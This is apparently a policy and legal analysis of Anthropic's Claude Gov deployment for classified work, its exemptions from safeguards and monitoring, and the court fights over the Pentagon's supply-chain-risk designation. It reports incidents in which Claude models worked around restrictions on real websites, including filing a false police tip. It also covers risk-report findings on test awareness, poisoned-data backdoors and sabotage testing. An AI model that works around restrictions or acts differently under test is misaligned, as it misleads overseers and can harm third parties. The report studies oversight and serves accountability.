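His percentages were a guess, made before OpenAI published its description of the safety stack. His reasons are more persuasive, especially for surveillance, where the prompt often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is acceptable. But they also apply to Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably enforce the ban on mass surveillance through training if the prompt doesn't show whose data Claude is analyzing. This helps explain why Anthropic fought so hard over the wording of its contract.

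OpenAI made nearly the opposite charge, saying that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was promoting its own deal, but Lin's later findings largely support this description in the case of Claude Gov. Safeguards that are 20% real would also stop more than monitoring software that cannot intervene. OpenAI's claim to have the better protection is harder to accept, because outsiders know its system only from the company's own account.

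The evidence about Anthropic is much better than that about its competitors because only Anthropic's arrangement has gone through a court case. The table covers the models each company supplies for classified work.

| Developer | Can it see how officials use the model? | Can it block a request? | Can it change the system? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No; it cannot read prompts or risk scores | Only through refusals the model learned in training | Not the running model; it can offer a new one for testing | **Court findings** by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, resting on an Anthropic declaration that the government did not rebut |
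| OpenAI | Enough to "independently verify" its red lines; whether staff read prompts or alerts is not public | Yes, through its safety stack; whether it may block lawful requests is not public | Yes, it runs and updates the classifiers | **Company statements** by OpenAI |
| Google | Not public | It has no veto over lawful operations; what its filters block is not public | It must help adjust its filters when the government asks | **Press reports** of the contract |
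| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |

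## Whether model-safety commitments cover government-only models

Usage limits restrict what customers do with a model. Developers also make safety commitments about the model itself, promising to test it for dangerous abilities, add protections that match the results, train it toward stated values and publish what they find. An all-lawful-uses term removes the usage limits but does not by itself cancel these commitments. Even if the Pentagon could use Claude for every lawful purpose, Anthropic could still test whether Claude would help a novice make a biological weapon or sabotage its assigned work.

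Whether a safety commitment covers a government-only model depends on its wording, and several of Anthropic's commitments are written for publicly available models.

### The ASL-2 limit and its successor

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses AI Safety Levels (ASL) to grade how much protection a model needs. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger defenses against theft of the model and against persistent attempts to use it to help with chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3's main defense against misuse is a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers in real time.

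In June 2024, Anthropic limited its new exceptions for government customers to ASL-2 models. The limit had no practical effect at the time, because the company had no ASL-3 models. But it implied that agencies would not automatically get the same exceptions for a more dangerous model.

That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May 2025 as the first release under the higher standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and those with Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors, and the improvement was below Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3, but the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for those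 protections.

By February 2026 the main Claude Gov model was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic gives variants the same level as the original. Yet a copy of Anthropic's help page archived in December 2025 still limited the exceptions to ASL-2. The Pentagon's terms evidently had no such limit in practice. Either Anthropic had dropped the limit without announcing it, or it regarded the Pentagon's terms as separate from the policy on the help page. The clause on government contracts in Anthropic's current usage policy does not mention an ASL.

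In practice, security clearances replaced the limit. The *Risk Report* lists Claude Gov, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, as one of the two most notable exemptions from the ASL-3 classifiers. The other is a life sciences company that can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations only to individual employees who can show that they need one. For Claude Gov, it relies on the government's vetting. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances, and Anthropic will serve "however many appropriately authorized users" want access, as far as capacity allows.

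Claude Gov is therefore an ASL-3 model without the classifiers that are the main ASL-3 protection against misuse. This can be defended, because the classifiers are meant to stop individuals or small groups with modest resources, and few such people can get onto an isolated network that requires a clearance and an accredited room. In October 2024, Anthropic had already described plans to use vetting as a "compensating control" for customers who needed looser safeguards.

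A security clearance mainly establishes that someone can be trusted with secrets, not that their job requires help with pathogens. Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, though an expert like that would gain less from a model than a novice would.

Monitoring is the other usual check on trusted users. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version required "a combination of access controls and monitoring" for these users. The *Risk Report* also cites continuing monitoring as one reason that abuse of an exemption is unlikely. But its model inventory says of Claude Gov that "we do not currently monitor usage". The government may do its own monitoring, since it holds the risk scores that Claude Gov records. If so, the safety case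 for this exemption depends on checks that Anthropic cannot see.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

When Anthropic releases a public model, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, behavior and safety tests. Claude Gov appears to have no system card of its own. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, states that the models underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as all other Claude models, but gives no results.

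The February 2026 *Risk Report* contains the first published alignment results for a Claude Gov model, in about a page. Anthropic used automated behavioral tests, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behavior. Because of "infrastructure limitations", it used a somewhat simpler setup than in its latest system card. It found that:

- Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse.
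- In some cases this went beyond the behavior that Anthropic had meant to change.
- Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.
- Claude Gov mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test.

Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage, the subject of that part of the report, but the model's increased cooperation matters more for usage limits. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse less in classified work, which also made it more cooperative with requests that Anthropic had not intended to permit. The public version omits how large the increase was and which kinds of request it involved. Those details would help outsiders judge how much protection is left, because refusals are the only technical protection that can stop Claude Gov from answering.

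Anthropic's tests of the original model are a better guide to Claude Gov's abilities than to its behavior. The company already tests for dangerous abilities using versions that rarely refuse, so the results should roughly apply to a variant that refuses less. But the *Risk Report* warns that small amounts of additional training can significantly change a model's alignment, and it treats an audit of every widely deployed new model as necessary to its argument. Yet its inventory describes the alignment of Claude Gov versions other than the Sonnet 4.5 one as "unknown". Those versions may be too weak or too little used to matter much, but "unknown" is hard to reconcile with the testing Anthropic promised in 2025, unless that testing covered other risks.

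Anthropic may not have had to publish even this much. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, risk reports must cover "all publicly deployed models" and certain models used inside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the same two categories in the version adopted in February. Claude Gov does not clearly belong to either, because the public cannot use it and it runs outside the company. Anthropic may add other models voluntarily, but the policy says this does not expand its commitments. On this reading, Anthropic could leave Claude Gov out of a later report without breaking its policy.

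The *Risk Report* also assumes that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic wrote that credible evidence to the contrary could undermine its assessment. Within weeks, newspapers reported that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran. Whether that amounts to heavy reliance depends on how closely officers checked Claude's suggestions, which Anthropic cannot see.

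### The constitution's coverage

*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes the values and priorities toward which the company trains Claude. It covers "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic says that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" the constitution, and that the company will keep evaluating how to make them meet the document's core objectives.

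The passage does not name Claude Gov, but it is fairly safe to infer that it applies, since Anthropic gives that model extra training for national security work and does not offer it to the public. The phrase "don't fully fit" still allows parts of the constitution to apply. Claude Gov is a lightly modified version of a public model and probably keeps most of that model's character. The *Risk Report* found only slight declines on many character traits, within the range of earlier models.

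An outsider cannot use the constitution to predict how Claude Gov will respond to a particular request, because Anthropic has not published which parts of the document it set aside for government users. If an officer asked for false news stories aimed at a foreign audience, a reader of the constitution could form a reasonable expectation of what public Claude would do, but not of what Claude Gov would do. Congress and the public would learn much more from a short list of the differences than from the present sentence, and the list would not have to describe any agency's work.

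### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's promise explicitly covers its classified work. In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, and was still unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

OpenAI's promise excludes a model like the one Anthropic makes for its own dangerous-capability tests, which almost never refuses, but allows one like Claude Gov. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are "key". The promise appears in the company's announcement but not in the contract sentences it quoted, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has agreed to it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or test results for the models it supplies to classified networks. Without them, outsiders cannot compare those models with the public versions.

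At least for the classifiers, Anthropic's own report supports OpenAI's criticism that other companies had "reduced or removed" guardrails. But OpenAI has so far published only assurances, whereas Anthropic has published a test of its government model, including an unflattering result.

Google and xAI appear to have published neither a system card for a classified version of Gemini or Grok nor a promise about how much safety training such a version keeps. Google is reportedly required to adjust its filters at the government's request, which suggests that its safeguards could change after any tests it ran before deployment. There is no comparable information about xAI to assess.

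### Who tests a classified deployment

Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model for security and for performance on realistic tasks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court did not mention tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons or commits sabotage. The Pentagon may run such tests, but it has not published any results.

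The *Risk Report* also acknowledges a weakness in Anthropic's own testing. An adversary might tamper with Claude's training data to give the model a hidden behavior that appears only in government work. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks such an attack is unlikely. But its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder, so it cannot be confident of catching one.

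Anthropic has a much closer arrangement with two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that their testers could try safeguards before release and attack versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and that they found weaknesses more effectively with this access. No public evidence shows that either body has tested Claude Gov, although CAISI seems well placed to do so.

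### Problems found months late

Anthropic has been slow to find some problems even where it held the records. On October 9, 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

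A failure in the safeguards themselves lasted much longer. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its August 2026 risk report, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Similar problems might take Anthropic longer to discover on a classified network, but this is an inference, not a documented fact. The inference seems sound for problems that can only be found in the prompts or logs, which Anthropic cannot read. It is weaker for the failures in the October report. A model on an isolated network cannot submit a tip to a public website, though an agent with access to internal databases could still change or delete the wrong records. Agencies may also watch their classified systems more closely than Anthropic watched its evaluations.

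The February *Risk Report* relied on that possibility. It argued that a government operator had a fairly good chance of noticing steps toward catastrophic harm, because the model's visible reasoning or clumsy actions would reveal them. The false police tip was far less serious than a catastrophe, but it was clumsy, and Anthropic still took two months to find and report it. Anthropic has since become less confident about alignment generally, and after the year's incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

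Anthropic also responded with more monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its checks to most internal use of AI agents and asking outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. Anthropic could ask agencies for similar commitments, but it cannot extend its monitoring to their networks.

### Secrecy and disclosure

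A detailed test report on a classified model could help an adversary. If the report showed that certain documents reliably confused Claude Gov, a foreign intelligence service could plant such documents where American analysts would collect them. A developer that expects lawsuits or bad press whenever it discloses a flaw may also test less or record less.

As with the contract exceptions, these reasons are stronger grounds for withholding details than for withholding general results. A refusal rate for broad categories of request, or a statement that a model passed or failed a sabotage test, would reveal little about any operation. Anthropic has already reported that Claude Gov cooperates more with apparent misuse, and it attributed the redactions in that section to "intellectual property protection", not national security.

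Disclosure also lets outsiders ask about what is missing. After Anthropic reported three incidents from its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could confirm there were no others. Anthropic had disclosed four by September 9. The blogger thezvi, initially skeptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one revealed alarming facts Anthropic "did not have to disclose". The company deserves credit for disclosing them voluntarily, but this also means that the public's knowledge depends on its willingness to continue.

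Outside reviewers could see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already provides for reviewers who read a nearly complete risk report, keep its sensitive contents confidential and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. But Anthropic is required to commission such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models capable of automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. A review requested by the trust may stay private, and Anthropic may withhold anything the law forbids it to share. Reviewers of Claude Gov would need security clearances and the consent of the agency using the model.

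## When the customer rejects the limits: the supply chain risk designations

A government agency that dislikes a developer's usage limits can usually buy a different model. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, Hegseth went much further. He declared the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain and tried to cut it off from every company that does business with the military. Two courts reviewed his decision under different laws, and only one court found it illegal.

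### Three months of drafts

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael argued by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, over the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and exchanged contract language. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the emails in her August order and called the private talks "staid and respectful".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and defended the remaining two mainly on technical grounds. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided another supplier suited it better. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

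Besides raising concerns about reliability, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon could have tried to settle the disagreement about reliability with more testing, but testing could not have settled a disagreement about values.

Meanwhile the dispute became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Both sides aired their views, but Michael later held this against only Anthropic.

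### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

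He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies give priority to government orders.

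Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. They do not entirely contradict each other, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But a buyer that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force that supplier to keep supplying it, so the two threats make more sense as pressure to sign.

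Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

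The paperwork came afterward. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, is dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". The emails in the court record end on March 4, the day Amodei's memo attacking OpenAI's deal leaked. Lin's order does not explain why the talks failed.

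### The "operational veto"

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael turned this into a legal argument, writing that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk.

Any contractual ban is a veto in the weak sense that the customer cannot do what it forbids without breaking the contract. A power to approve or stop individual missions would go further. Michael's evidence that Anthropic wanted such a power was its alleged demand that the Pentagon call the company for exceptions to its red lines. He gave this explanation in a declaration on March 24, three weeks after his memorandum.

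Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits. She treated the telephone call as part of an offer to allow exceptions, which would have loosened the limits. The Pentagon still had good reason to dislike the idea, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company executive to answer the phone. The two sides could have dealt with this by agreeing on emergency exceptions in advance.

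Michael also cited the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a live operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Before the February 27 orders, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

His assurance covered one operation but not what Anthropic would do if it did object to another. According to the technical record, Anthropic could have complained or withheld the next model but could not have stopped the one in use. Even those options would worry a military planning to rely on Claude for years.

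### One dispute under two laws

Hegseth used two laws with similar wording. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after the Senate raised concerns in 2010 that global technology supply chains exposed military networks to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agencies across the government.

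Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under section 4713. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in an ordinary trial court. On March 9 it therefore filed one case in Washington and another in California.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
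| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
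| Notice to the supplier | No standard requirement in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Result | Lin ruled it unlawful on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, by two votes to one |

The words "adversary" and "subvert" make section 3252 hard to use against an American company that argues openly about a contract. The other law uses the broader terms "any person" and "manipulate". The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about Anthropic without disagreeing about what either law means. Their larger disagreement is about the facts and the Constitution.

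### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's measures. The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

Lin drew most of her evidence from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing, which undercut the claim that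 its refusal to sign had caused them.

The timing is more ambiguous than Lin suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to the contract term. That looks like hard bargaining as much as punishment for speech. Lin answered that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. Bargaining would also be a poor defense under section 3252, which requires a finding of danger and does not allow the Pentagon to use the label as leverage.

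*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covered the July 30 hearing live. Lin said she asked at oral argument whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The government may skip that step in an emergency, but Lin saw none, since deployed models do not change and the Pentagon decides when to install new ones. If the government had heard from Anthropic first, the company's engineers could have corrected Michael, whose main fear was that Anthropic could access a running copy of Claude.

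Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to follow the law's procedures. He wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither his determination nor his letters to Congress discussed any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth instead relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

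The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin granted Anthropic a permanent injunction and set aside the designation. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" and considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory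 Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September 25 majority opinion, which Rao joined. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk covered by section 4713. Anthropic admitted that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over a live operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

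On this reasoning, the Pentagon does not have to show that Anthropic wishes it harm. Anthropic decides through training what each new version of Claude will refuse, and that influence can be a risk whatever the company's motive. Anthropic's inability to access or change a running copy matters much less here than it did to Lin.

The wording of section 4713 gives this view some support. To "manipulate" a product can mean just to shape or control it, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in its list. But the neighboring word "sabotage" suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicate which threats it meant. Another problem with the broad reading is that every developer shapes its model in training, so every developer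 could meet the definition, and only the Pentagon's judgment would determine which ones to exclude.

Lin and Katsas also described the same facts differently. Lin attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of commercial Claude and found that the question about the live operation had led to nothing. The majority treated the refusals and that dispute as reasons to doubt Claude's performance in war.

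Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to a Reuters report in Defense News. His concern is reasonable, because Claude Gov keeps some of the refusals it learned in training and might refuse a request at a bad moment. But removing the two restrictions from Anthropic's contract would not have changed Claude's training. Other developers' models can refuse requests too, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black box.

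The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. This conflicts with Lin's finding that the contract position alone would not have led to the government's measures. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the decision and then given it a fair opportunity to contest it. Section 4713 allows later notice in urgent cases. But Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with urgency. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring this while banning contractors from using Claude.

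Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She apparently dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet it, but that would have been a reason to side with the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

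### What a supplier can still insist on

Neither court held that usage limits are illegal or that the Pentagon must accept them. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

Under Lin's ruling, a supplier that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why may lose the contract, but the government may not punish the explanation with a ban across all agencies or treat open insistence on a term as sabotage under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers much less protection. If the Pentagon considers a term essential, it can exclude a supplier for refusing it without violating the First Amendment, and it can treat a model's restrictions as a security risk under section 4713. A supplier that keeps its usage policy can lose its own Pentagon contracts and its place in other companies'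 Pentagon contracts.

That last consequence is especially serious for developers that sell through integrators. If the Pentagon only stopped buying from Anthropic, Palantir could still offer it software that includes Claude. An exclusion under section 4713 prevents that. The D.C. Circuit is the only appeals court that hears these challenges, so its reading applies to exclusions by every agency, not just the Pentagon. An agency would still have to find a national security risk and explain why milder measures would not be enough.

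The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, objected to this wider reach. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision "troubling" and warns that it leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

### Removing Claude from government work

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff received internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Some of these agencies had little to do with the military systems that section 3252 protects.

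Lin temporarily blocked the orders on March 26, but her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The section 4713 designation remained in force after the D.C. Circuit's April decision. According to MeriTalk, contractors therefore could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

The Pentagon went ahead with the removal. Maven was already on other models by September, and the rest reportedly followed by October. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government later argued to Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction.

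The removal order, which also covered contractors, called for compliance "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A contractor can comply fairly easily when its product calls Claude directly, but it is much harder to decide what to do about code that an engineer wrote with Claude's help a year earlier.

The rules under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", so they probably did not cover a company's ordinary office use of Claude. Section 4713 lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier in work for that agency. This clearly covers Claude inside a Pentagon product, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers code that an engineer wrote with Claude's help. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on work that Claude had helped to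 produce.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Eliminating them would go further than the surviving designation requires. If many contractors did so out of caution, they could bring about much of the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

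Anthropic's customers had reacted similarly in March, when more than 100 businesses contacted the company with doubts about it and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had blocked most of the measures.

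### Continued interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

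The NSA's use is the hardest to explain, because the agency is part of the Pentagon and the section 4713 designation was in force. Anthropic said it had committed resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". If the NSA paid nothing, it may not have needed a contract that the designation would forbid, but no public document confirms this.

Lin regarded the interest in Mythos as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, and the government submitted no evidence to explain that interest. A model that finds flaws in government software would be especially dangerous to accept from a suspected saboteur, though the government could have argued that searching software for flaws is less risky than planning combat operations.

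### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's decision.

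Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse expects one because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The court had not decided by November 20, and the Clearinghouse's mid-November summary of the case mentions no settlement.

The California case may also continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Even if Anthropic wins the California case, the section 4713 exclusion will stand unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

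## Who should set the limits

The courts ruled on whether the government may punish a supplier for its usage limits, but not on who should set them. Some people would leave that to the Pentagon and the president, some to the developer and some to Congress. Others think developers should not supply military and intelligence users at all.

### Elected government should decide

The Pentagon's position is that the government, not AI companies, should set the limits, and Justice Department lawyers defended it in court. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeals court. Thayer (2026), the AFPI lawyer who wrote the brief, restated the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* the day after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. Thayer began with accountability, writing that the terms of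 war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and not to "profit-seeking corporations". Voters have no way to remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president.

However, voters can't hold officials to account for actions they don't know about, and much of this work is secret, as the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was until 2013. Thayer could reply that a company's decisions are often secret too, and that classified programs at least answer to congressional committees and inspectors general. That is a good reason to prefer officials to executives, but it doesn't show that existing oversight is good enough.

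The Pentagon can decline to sign a contract that forbids a lawful use, which weakens the next premise, that a supplier's limit works as a veto over lawful operations. A group of former judges wrote in a brief quoted by KVIA that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic." President Trump went further than the veto claim in February, accusing Anthropic of forcing the Pentagon to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). But a contract that forbids a lawful use does not make anyone violate the Constitution.

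Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects when a company becomes embedded in military systems and still reserves "a private veto over lawful operations". Whether a supplier's restrictions amount to a veto therefore depends on how hard the supplier is to replace.

Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier can build restrictions into its model or terms, change the model's behavior in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. Each of these gives the supplier more influence once an agency has organized its work around the model, even if the supplier means no harm. Wei and Shu propose that the government own the software around the model, including the parts that route requests, apply restrictions, keep logs and authorize action, so that it could replace one company's model with another's.

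The paper reports no experiment, but the Pentagon has since made this kind of replacement. According to Emil Michael, Maven moved off Claude in less than six months. Several months is a long time in a war, but a customer that can leave within months is not subject to a permanent veto. Better software could make switching faster without requiring every supplier to permit every lawful use. Faster switching would not help if all the good suppliers insisted on the same limits, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with several that accepted lawful operational use.

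### A lawful but dangerous use

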